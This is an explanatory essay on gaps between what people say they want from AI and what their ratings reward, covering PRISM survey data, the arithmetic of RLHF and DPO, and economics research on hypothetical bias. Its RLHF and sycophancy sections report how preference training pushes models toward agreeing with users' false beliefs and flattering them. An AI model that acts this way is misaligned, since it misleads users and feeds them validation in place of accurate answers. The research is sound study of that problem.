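# Gaps between what people say they want from AI and what they reward

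## Stated and revealed preferences, and how ratings train an AI

People tell developers what they want from an AI system in surveys and written instructions. They also show it through the answers they rate highly and the systems they go back to. Developers use both kinds of evidence, but training relies heavily on ratings, and what people reward does not always match what they ask for.

In late 2023, the researchers behind the PRISM dataset asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to imagine writing the core principles that an AI should always follow. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that 49% of them asked for truthfulness, and that less than a quarter asked for any other single value.

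People can give lower ratings to a more accurate chatbot. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of several versions of the same chatbot. One version had no special instructions. Another had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user brought new evidence or a good reason. On a separate test of factual questions, with repeated pushback in favour of a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. But people who talked to the accuracy-first version gave it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one, and trusted it less.

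A stated-revealed gap in the strict sense requires the same people to state and reveal preferences about the same feature of AI behaviour. Here, different people wrote the principles and gave the ratings. The ratings came from discussions of opinion, while the accuracy figures came from factual questions. The instructions also changed the chatbot's manner along with its substance, so participants may have been marking down bluntness. It is therefore too early to conclude that people ask for truth and then punish it. PRISM comes closer to a strict test because the same participants stated their preferences and rated answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that these participants put the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, but that the feature most strongly associated with their ratings was length, which nobody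 had asked them about.

### Saying and choosing

The distinction comes from economics. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, an instruction or a written rule. A revealed preference is what the person's choices, ratings or usage imply they want. The idea of revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 that economists define preference through choice rather than states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version, in which a person finds X at least as good as Y if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y.

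A choice shows that someone prefers one option to another only if both were available. When a user picks the better of two flattering answers, the choice doesn't show whether they would have preferred one without flattery.

Economists have mostly not adopted Samuelson's more radical aim of eliminating mental states altogether, and one objection to it applies directly to AI: choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. A person who picks a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one may want the truth as much as anyone, but have misjudged which answer was right. Stated preferences are also ambiguous. An answer may honestly report what the person finds on looking inward, or it may be just another behaviour, like writing "truthfulness" because that is what people usually write. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether stated preferences or choices deserve more weight.

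### What each signal costs the person

It helps to order the available signals by how much a person gives up to send them. The order is rough and runs from stating a preference to spending money.

Answering a survey takes the least effort. PRISM's participants moved a slider, and its position didn't affect anything they would later receive. Economists call the difference between such answers and real choices hypothetical bias. Writing a rule takes more thought and lets people express things a slider can't. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. Still, the answers averaged about 40 words, and the researchers treat them as top-of-mind views.

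Rating an AI's answer falls somewhere between stating a preference and revealing one. It resembles a choice, since the rater sees real answers, all of them available, and favours one, but the rater gives up almost nothing by doing so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that for HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. They did not have to act on the advice.

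Some ratings may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that raters have to enter something even when the content, such as a routine greeting, gives them nothing to prefer. They also observe that raters may form views on questions of value on the spot, from whatever is salient. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other.

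A thumbs up or down takes no more effort than a rating, but it comes from a user with a question of their own, and few users bother. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a training reward built on "Love" reactions. The reactions were sparse, though they did correlate with users staying for the long term, and the paper warns that this reward would over-weight positive tone if developers used it alone. (OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.)

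Evidence is mixed on whether people choose to spend more time with sycophantic AI, which agrees with, flatters or validates users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants chose whether to keep the same chatbot for a later task, and the researchers carried out that choice for some of them, so the decision could have real consequences. These participants, if anything, slightly disliked a version more sycophantic than the ordinary one, though the ordinary one may already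 have flattered them about as much as they liked.

Payment is the signal people are least likely to send without thinking. But it is hard to interpret, because a subscription covers everything a system does, and a developer can't tell from a cancellation whether the problem was accuracy, warmth or price. Return visits are hard to interpret for the same reason. A rating is weak evidence of what someone would give up, but it applies to one particular answer.

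### How preference training works

Developers train on ratings largely because of that specificity and the low price. Preference training adjusts an AI to give answers people rate highly. The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three steps.

Developers start with a language model trained on a huge amount of text, then train it further on examples of good answers. We call the result the "original model."

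Next they have the original model write two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. This is a pairwise rating. From many such ratings they fit a reward model, which gives any answer A a numerical score r(A). The usual link between scores and ratings is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded ratings most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves every chance of winning the same.

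Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize pairwise ratings for not recording why a person preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether they were expressing a personal taste or a view of the public good. Raters who want truthful answers can affect the scores only by spotting the truthful answer and picking it. Their general wish for truth does not otherwise influence training unless the developer includes it in the instructions for raters or in a constitution, a written list of principles that the AI is meant to follow.

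In the last step, developers train the model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

maximise: average r − β × (drift from the original model)

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old probability, averaged over the answers the new model gives. Drift is penalized because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to the ones people rated, and because without the penalty the model may give the same high-scoring answer every time. The larger the number β (beta), the more heavily drift is penalized.

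This problem has an exact solution. For each possible answer to a prompt:

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The reason for the exponential is that making an answer more likely earns its score r, but costs β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has grown. At the optimum these balance, so the logarithm of that factor equals r/β, apart from a constant that all answers to the prompt share.

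Rafailov and colleagues' contribution was to rearrange this solution so that developers can train directly on the ratings, without fitting a separate reward model. Their method is designed to reach the same optimum, so the arithmetic below also applies to it.

### How a 60% preference becomes 98% of answers

Suppose that raters, faced with an agreeable answer and a less agreeable one, pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. That is a pretty mild preference. By the Bradley-Terry formula the gap in reward is

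r(agreeable) − r(other) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

Suppose also that the original model gives agreeable answers half the time, and that β is 0.1. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.405/0.1), which equals (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. The odds rise from 1:1 to about 58:1, so the share of agreeable answers rises from 50% to about 98%.

The result depends heavily on β, and somewhat on where the model starts:

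| β | Odds multiplied by | Share after training, from 50% | Share after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 87% |

If β is 1 and the model starts at 50/50, it reproduces the raters' 60/40 split, but any lower β exaggerates that split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this bias to the drift penalty itself and calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

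The 60% is close to what real ratings contain. Working at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an automated grader to measure how agreeable the preferred answers were in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. Excluding the many pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both datasets. In the third, Community Alignment, it won only about 52% of the time, but the same arithmetic (β of 0.1, even start) would still turn that into 73%. These figures don't measure how much people like flattery, because the user was often right and agreement was then the proper response.

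The example also makes the strong assumption that answers differ only in agreeableness. Exponential reweighting can exaggerate a good preference as much as a bad one. If correct answers also beat incorrect ones 70% of the time, and the two effects add up, then a correct but disagreeable answer scores 0.44 above an agreeable wrong one, and training amplifies correctness instead.

The training also treats the raters as one slightly noisy person. A 60% win rate for agreement produces a reward gap of 0.405 whether everybody leans a little towards agreement or 60% of people always want it and 40% never do. In the second case, the 40% end up with a model that almost never answers the way they prefer.

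Finally, the calculation assumes that the reward model fits the ratings perfectly and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Developers usually stop well before that. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) add in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that real reward models are built from a finite number of comparisons, and that limited model capacity and computing power constrain training. So the 98% is better read as a sign of which way the ratings push the AI than as a forecast.

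The direction does seem to be right. Shapira and colleagues proved that light training of this kind makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs if the reward model scores agreement above correction on average. They then took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, sampling more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement with the user's mistake more common, while on the rest it made agreement less common.

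## What economics experiments found when hypothetical choices became real

People give up very little when they rate something or answer a survey. For half a century, economists have measured how answers change when people have to pay for what they say they want.

Endangered species and clean coastlines have no market price, so researchers have to ask the public what it would pay to protect them. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) traces interest in such estimates to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a figure on cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaska's wildlife. Companies have a similar problem with products that don't exist yet.

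### The standard experiment

Researchers take one good and one way of asking about it. They ask some people what they would pay, with nothing at stake, and make other people pay for real. If nothing else differs, the gap between the two averages is hypothetical bias. The usual measure is a ratio:

ratio = average stated willingness to pay / average real willingness to pay

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and 1.5 means that people overstate by 50%.

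When a purchase is real, buyers normally have a reason to name a low price, which makes it hard to measure the most they would pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes methods that remove this incentive. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, a person names the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the named amount, the person has to buy at that price. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a jar of honey is worth $10 to someone. If they name $14, they may have to buy it for $13, and if they name $6, they may miss the chance to buy it for $8. The amount they name never affects the price, so they do best by naming $10. A Vickrey auction also separates the price from the winner's own bid, because the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

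In a classic 1987 experiment, Dickie, Fisher and Gerking asked some households how many pints of strawberries they would buy at a given price, and gave other households the chance to buy them. Each household saw only one version of the offer, so nobody could adjust a real purchase to match an earlier promise. Strawberries are an easy case because they are cheap and most people have bought them before and know whether they like them. Even so, economists disagreed about whether there was a gap. Dickie and colleagues concluded that the survey answers were consistent with the sales. But *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) reports that Harrison and Rutström later looked at the data in more detail and found mixed results, with stated values on average 58% higher than real ones.

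The gap is harder to dispute in other experiments. In a 1994 experiment by Neill, Cummings and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $109 for something that people spending real money valued at only $12. The stated amount was about nine times the real one, and Schmidt and Bijmolt note that this excludes the most extreme answers.

### How large the bias is

Because results varied this much, economists turned to meta-analysis, which pools many studies. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both stated and real values, and kept the 28 that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same method for both. These gave 83 comparisons. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 131 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, used 462 comparisons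 from 87 studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt used 115 comparisons from 77 studies, covering only consumer goods and services.

The table shows what each would predict for someone who says they would pay $20.

| Estimate | Ratio | Predicted real payment |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Bijmolt, average | 1.21 | $16.53 |
| Murphy and colleagues, median | 1.35 | $14.81 |
| Atozou and colleagues, median | 1.41 | $14.18 |
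| Penn and Hu, average | about 2 | $10.00 |
| Atozou and colleagues, average | 2.11 | $9.48 |
| Murphy and colleagues, average | 2.60 | $7.69 |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few very large ratios. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest ratios average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54. The largest is 25, and some are below 1, meaning that people offered more when the money was real. The overall average of 2.60 describes the typical experiment poorly because 70% of the ratios are below 2.

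Schmidt and Bijmolt get a much lower average partly because they dropped two extreme comparisons, including the one from 1994, and partly because they averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of large ones. For ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 25, the ordinary average is 7, the average based on logarithms is 2.2, and the median is 1. All three are valid summaries, but they measure different things.

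The pooled samples also include experiments in which researchers tried to remove the bias. When Atozou and colleagues excluded those, the median rose from 1.41 to 1.58 and the average from 2.11 to 2.52. Someone correcting a survey that took no such precautions should probably start from the higher figures.

### Public goods, choices and other suspects

Many economists expected more bias for public goods, such as protecting a forest, than for private ones, such as a calculator, because people have practice at buying private goods. An influential early meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) found less bias for private goods, and so did Penn and Hu. But another, by Foster and Burrows (2017), found more. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians are almost identical, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. The difference between public and private goods can't explain much of the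 spread if researchers don't agree on its direction.

The method of asking seems a better explanation for differences in bias, though the evidence is conflicting. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a figure themselves. Seeing the alternatives may make people think harder about what they would be giving up. Schmidt and Bijmolt found nearly the opposite. Asking people directly what they would pay gave about 10 percentage points less bias than inferring it from a series of choices between products.

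Part of this conflict comes from labels. Murphy and colleagues classify a question such as "Would you buy this for $15?" as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt classify it as a direct question. Labels don't explain the whole conflict, because Penn and Hu found that choice experiments, in which people pick among several described options, reduce the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people facing a long run of choices may make the first one more or less at random and then stay consistent with it, so their answers would look like stable preferences without being accurate. That possibility matters for AI because raters also make many choices in a row.

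Other explanations have no better support. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, Schmidt and Bijmolt found less, and Penn and Hu found no reliable difference. Murphy and colleagues attribute this instability to the lack of a theory of why the bias happens. Without one, researchers choose which factors to include by intuition, and a few unusual studies can change the result. They re-examined List and Gallet's work and found that one of its main results depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had also used different methods for its stated and real amounts.

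### Why no single correction is safe

Dividing a stated value by a fixed ratio can give a misleading estimate of what people would really pay, because the suggested ratios differ. A panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration suggested halving stated values, as Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) mention in an earlier version of their paper. Halving a stated $20 gives $10, while dividing it by the median ratio of 1.35 gives nearly $15. A company that based its price on the wrong estimate would charge about a third too little or half too much.

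The ratio also seems to change with the amount. Murphy and colleagues' simplest equation predicts the real value from the stated one alone:

ln(real) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × (ln(stated))²

Putting in $20 gives a predicted actual payment of about $8.20, a ratio of 2.4. Elsewhere, the same paper gives predicted ratios of about 1 for a stated $10, 1.5 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50, which imply an actual payment of roughly $14 for a stated $20. Both predictions come from the same 28 studies. In both, larger stated amounts need a larger correction, but the size of the correction for an everyday purchase differs.

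A correction can also give the right average without being right for any individual. *Testing for Hypothetical Bias in Contingent Valuation* suggests that people who say yes to a hypothetical price fall into two groups, those who would pay it and those who wouldn't. If half of the people who say they would pay $20 would actually pay $20 and the other half would pay nothing, halving every answer gives the correct average of $10, but none of them would pay that amount.

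Finally, dividing every answer by the same number can't fix a wrong ranking, because it leaves the order unchanged. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate that people asked directly overstate what they would pay by 9% for convenience goods, which they buy without much thought, and by 28% for specialty goods, which take serious effort to choose. Suppose people state $20 for a specialty good and $18 for a convenience good. The predicted real values are $15.63 for the specialty good and $16.51 for the convenience good, which reverses the stated order.

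### Three remedies

Instead of correcting answers afterwards with a ratio, researchers can try to get better answers.

The simplest method is a warning, which economists call cheap talk. Before asking what people would pay, researchers tell them that survey respondents often overstate this amount and ask them not to. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) combined 67 studies and found that the warning lowers stated values by about 20% on average. Crane reports a 41% reduction from Penn and Hu's earlier analysis, which is consistent with this because it is a share of the gap between stated and real values. If people would really pay $10 but say $20, a 20% cut brings their answer down to $16, which removes $4 of the $10 gap, or 40%.

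A warning only pushes answers down, so it could make accurate answers too low, but it seems to have a larger effect when there is more bias to remove. Penn and Hu suggest that some experiments found no effect because there may have been little bias to begin with.

Researchers can also ask people who say yes to a price how certain they are, and count an unsure yes as a no. According to Crane, this closed 99% of the gap. Atozou and colleagues also found it more effective than cheap talk. Their estimates imply that it cuts the ratio by almost half, compared with a quarter for cheap talk. The weakness is that researchers have to decide how certain a yes must be to count, which Atozou and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective. A researcher who already knows the real figure can find a cut-off that reproduces it, but it's much harder to choose one in advance for a product nobody has sold.

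The remaining remedy is to make the answers matter. Researchers might tell people that officials will use the results to decide whether to fund a programme, which gives them a reason to answer carefully even though they won't pay on the spot. Economists call this consequentiality, and Crane reports that it closed 95% of the gap. I would trust that figure less than the others if it stood alone, but

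## Studies that compared what the same people said and chose

Several teams have asked people what they want from AI and then watched the same people choose. These studies can test whether the people who say they care most about something are also the ones who act on it, which can't be learned by comparing one group's stated values with another group's payments. The largest body of evidence comes from PRISM.

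### How PRISM recorded both signals

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in November and December 2023. They recruited crowdworkers online and paid them £9 an hour, regardless of their answers. Before talking to any AI, participants used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. The sliders recorded scores from 0 to 100 but didn't display them, so participants couldn't use one number as an anchor for the next.

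Participants then held about six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four AI models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on another slider, from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, but the ratings did not affect anyone's pay. Afterwards, participants rated how well the winning answer had done on each attribute from the survey, and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice.

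Kirk and colleagues avoid calling these ratings revealed preferences, because economists use that term for preferences inferred from choices under particular assumptions. They also found that what people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with what they called important when explaining a choice. They suggested that the conversations, the models or the task design might be responsible, but did not pursue this further.

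Chen and colleagues took up the question in October 2026. They used 29,347 ratings that 1,396 of the participants had given to answers from 21 models. Their main tool was a regression, which estimates how much each feature of an answer adds to or takes from its rating:

rating = conversation baseline + sum of (weight × amount of each feature) + model effect + position effect + noise

The conversation baseline matters most because some people rate everything generously and some prompts are easier to answer well. With a separate baseline for each conversation, the regression compares only one person's ratings of replies to the same prompt, so these differences can't distort the weights. The model effect accounts for each AI model's general popularity, and the position effect accounts for any advantage from where a reply appeared on the screen.

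### What people rewarded

Chen and colleagues used software to measure twelve features of each answer. They designed seven as proxies for the attributes in the survey. For example, they counted cautious phrases, such as advice to see a professional, as a proxy for safety, and numbers and capitalised words as a proxy for factuality. The other five features, including length, had no counterpart in the survey.

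The last column of the table gives the change in rating associated with a one standard deviation increase in a feature. One standard deviation is roughly a typical difference between answers to the same prompt.

| Feature of the answer | Survey attribute it stood for | Average stated importance | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | none | not asked | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | 89.6 | +3.69 |
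| Lists and headings | none | not asked | +1.93 |
| Coherence (few cut-offs or repetitions) | Fluency | 86.8 | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | Values | 54.2 | +0.83 |
| Phrases marking different viewpoints | Diversity of views | 76.0 | +0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | none | not asked | +0.19 |
| Praise or validation phrases | none | not asked | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | 80.5 | +0.05 |
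| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | 69.8 | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | 88.7 | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | none | not asked | −2.14 |

Participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100, yet cautious phrases made almost no difference to their ratings of answers, and refusals lowered them. The gap appears even larger for factuality, which participants rated as more important than safety but which had a slightly negative weight in their ratings of answers. However, Chen and colleagues measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is true, and they had no independent check of the answers' accuracy. PRISM therefore can't be used to determine whether people reward true answers.

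People did not reward stock phrases of praise, such as "great question", either. That is mildly reassuring about flattery, but counting such phrases would miss answers that simply side with the user.

The higher scores for longer answers are also weaker evidence of a gap than they seem. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep to 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't outweigh everything else, and the median answer was 57 words. At that size, a longer answer may well be fuller rather than padded. People also gave length more weight when they had written a long prompt and when the topic was controversial, as one would expect if they wanted an answer full enough for the question.

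The twelve features in the table together explain only a modest part of the variation in ratings. Model identity and answer position accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding the features raised this to 25.6%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

### Whether priorities predict ratings

The average weight people give caution can be near zero because some reward it and others mark it down. A better test than the average is whether people who say they care more about safety also give caution more weight.

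Most participants pushed most of the sliders towards the top, so Chen and colleagues worked with relative priorities, meaning how far a person rated one attribute above or below their own average. They then let each weight vary with the priority:

a person's weight on caution phrases = average weight + γ × that person's relative priority on safety

A positive γ (gamma) means that people who prioritise safety, for example, reward caution phrases more than other people do, while a γ of zero means that knowing someone's priorities doesn't help predict what they reward. Chen and colleagues estimated γ for each of the seven attributes and got an average of 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so they could not distinguish it from zero. Helpfulness came closest to an exception, because people who prioritised it seemed to reward relevance more, by 0.69 points. But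 with seven attributes tested, a result that size could easily occur by chance.

On its own, this analysis would suggest that what people say they want has almost nothing to do with what they reward. Chen and colleagues then measured the same attributes in another way. They split the participants at random into two halves and used the first half's opinions to give each AI model a reputation on each attribute, such as how safe or factual people found its answers. Among the second half, they tested whether people who prioritised safety, for example, gave higher ratings to models that the first half had found safe.

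With both kinds of measure in the same regression, the average γ was 0.00 for the text features and 0.85 for the reputations. An intermediate measure, which weighted all twelve features by how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave 0.33. The ratings and sliders were the same in each case and only the measure of "safe" or "factual" changed, so the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers measure the attribute that people were asked about.

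The 0.85 might reflect a general liking for good models, because the models that people found factual were mostly also the ones they found helpful, safe and fluent. The average correlation between these reputations was 0.92. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by deliberately mismatching the pairs, for instance by checking whether people who prioritised safety favoured models with a reputation for creativity. The average γ was −0.06 for mismatched pairs and 0.93 for correctly matched pairs in the same kind of test, a difference that a general liking for good models would not produce.

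Still, 0.85 points is small on a 100-point scale, where the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. People's priorities shift the ratings in the right direction, but only slightly. Chen and colleagues added the comparison between measures after writing their analysis plan, so repeating it on new data is more important than repeating the planned test.

### Limited self-insight or mismatched measures

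Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for why a person's priorities would correspond to other people's impressions of a model but not to the text it wrote. More than one may be true.

People may have limited insight into their own judgments. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that when people explain a judgment, they often report a plausible theory of what should have influenced them. Later experiments found that people will even explain choices they didn't make. On this view, someone who sets the safety slider to 90 is describing a person who cares about safety, and may not know what influences their own choice among four answers.

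Alternatively, the measures may not match what people mean. Readers can't observe factuality directly, so they infer it from clues. When Chen and colleagues compared the text features with participants' own impressions, most of the features matched those impressions poorly. The number of caution phrases had essentially no relation to how safe people found an answer, and numbers and capitalised words had almost none to how factual they found it. Length was a better indicator than either, as people tended to see longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints.

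A preference for longer answers need not conflict with what people say they want. Someone who wants facts may pick the longer answer because it looks more factual. A reward model fitted to such ratings would still learn to favour length.

The two remaining explanations are more technical. First, a model's reputation averages many people's opinions, so it is a steadier measure than a count of phrases in one short answer, and steadier measures tend to show stronger relationships. Second, what people reward varies with the request, and a single slider can't capture that variation. For example, the penalty for refusals was about half as large in conversations about controversial topics.

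Chen and colleagues conclude that mismatched measures plausibly explain part of the gap, without ruling out other explanations. That seems right. The mismatch test is good evidence that people's stated priorities are informative, but it doesn't show that people know what drives their ratings. Participants' explanations of their choices don't settle that question either. The explanations closely matched participants' impressions of the winning answer and were barely related to its measurable features. But participants gave both at the same time, after picking a winner, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

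### Two studies of misjudged influences

Other researchers have made stronger claims about how poorly people know their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI to draft an email for them. They wrote 16 scenarios that combined four properties: whether the email was urgent, whether it took effort to write, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the one in each pair where they would rather have help. Afterwards, they ranked the four properties by how much they thought each had influenced their choices.

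Participants ranked urgency first, but urgency had no overall relationship with their choices, whereas the effort of writing the email had a correlation of 0.60 with them across the 16 scenarios. Lai and colleagues describe this as a complete inversion of people's preferences. A simple rule that weighted the four properties by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on their actual choices.

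"Complete inversion" overstates the difference, though. On a scale where 1 is the top rank, urgency averaged 2.06 and effort 2.18, so participants ranked effort, the property that best predicted their choices, a very close second. The rule based on stated rankings turned this near-tie into weights of 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, which exaggerated the difference between them. The rule based on choices also had an advantage, since its weights appear to come from the same 750 choices it was tested on.

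Participants may also have considered urgency throughout, even if its average effect was zero, because it could make them want help with some emails and want to write others themselves. They seemed keener to have help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was new, perhaps because they trusted an AI with predictable replies. With only 16 scenarios to compare, there is too little data to confirm this.

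The study's best evidence for misperception is what participants wrote. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave on the spot, but 66% of them mentioned it when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails come to mind easily because they are stressful, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't feel like writing it". Both are reasonable guesses. But the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of 750 brief explanations and the second is a share of 50 longer reflections, which had room for more themes.

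Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of misjudgment in *First Impressions*, which tested whether people know which information changed their minds. The 278 participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a product, such as a camera or a dog leash. They read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then whichever they hadn't yet seen. At each stage they said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers measured the influence of the summary and of the reviews by how much these answers changed immediately after participants read each one.

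When asked how helpful the three sources had been, participants ranked the reviews well above the other two. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The ranking agreed with the measured influence on buying in about two-thirds of cases. In 27.8% of cases, participants ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had influenced their buying more. The opposite mistake occurred in 4.8% of cases.

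Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance on AI. But a source can be helpful without changing someone's mind. Suppose a person reads a glowing AI summary, raises their opinion of the camera by two points, and then reads four reviews that confirm it. The measured influence of the reviews is zero because the person's opinion doesn't change again. Yet the reviews may be why they now trust that opinion, and it would be reasonable to call them the more helpful source. The summaries did influence people far more when they came first. The comparison was also exploratory, and a cleaner version would ask people directly which source had changed their mind.

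Neither study had real stakes, since nobody sent an email in Lai and colleagues' study or bought a camera in Wang and colleagues' study. Each compares one kind of hypothetical answer with another, so the hypothetical bias described in the previous section applies to the "revealed" preferences as well as the stated ones.

### Asking for something concrete

If the gap arises partly because "safe" and "factual" are abstract, it might narrow when people name something specific. PRISM allows a partial test, because participants could comment freely after each conversation. Chen and colleagues found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers, and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

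These comments did match the ratings. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would have a weight on length about 6 points lower than someone who never mentioned it, enough to cancel the average bonus of 5.56. The relationship held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't merely describing ratings they had just given. Relative priorities on the seven sliders, however, did not detectably predict the weight on length.

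Developers should probably ask concrete questions, but the comparison between the sliders and the comments isn't quite fair. Participants set the sliders before they had seen any answers, and wrote the comments after reading several. They may have learned what they wanted by being annoyed when they didn't get it. They had no slider for length at the start, so the data can't separate the benefit of a concrete question from the benefit of experience. The software that searched the comments for requests also made mistakes. When a human coder checked a sample, about three-quarters of the requests it had flagged were real, and it had missed roughly four out of five of the requests that people made.

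### Predicting the next choice

For a developer who wants to personalise an AI, the more practical question is whether any of this information helps predict what a particular person will prefer. Chen and colleagues started with a pooled model, which treats everyone alike. Given two answers to the same prompt, it picked the one the person had rated higher 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then added information about the individual.

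| Added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's taste for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Survey sliders, matched with the models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Survey sliders, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | +1.11 |

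A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one extra correct prediction in every 770. Improving the model of what people in general like raised accuracy more than eight times as much as using anything Chen and colleagues knew about the individual.

This is odd, because people do differ. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23, in units of a person's own spread of ratings, and varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in ten prefers shorter answers. The difficulty is finding out who they are. Participants had a median of six conversations, and when the researchers estimated a person's weights from one half of those conversations and again from the other half, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Their simulations gave the same result even with real differences built in, so the problem is a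 shortage of data and not a shortage of individuality. (In a later experiment, other researchers trained models on the ratings of returning PRISM participants.)

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected many more choices per person. They paid 60 readers a flat $100 each to fill in a survey about their reading habits and tastes, and then to choose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy. Most methods that used the survey answers were less than 62% accurate. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use for predicting choices.

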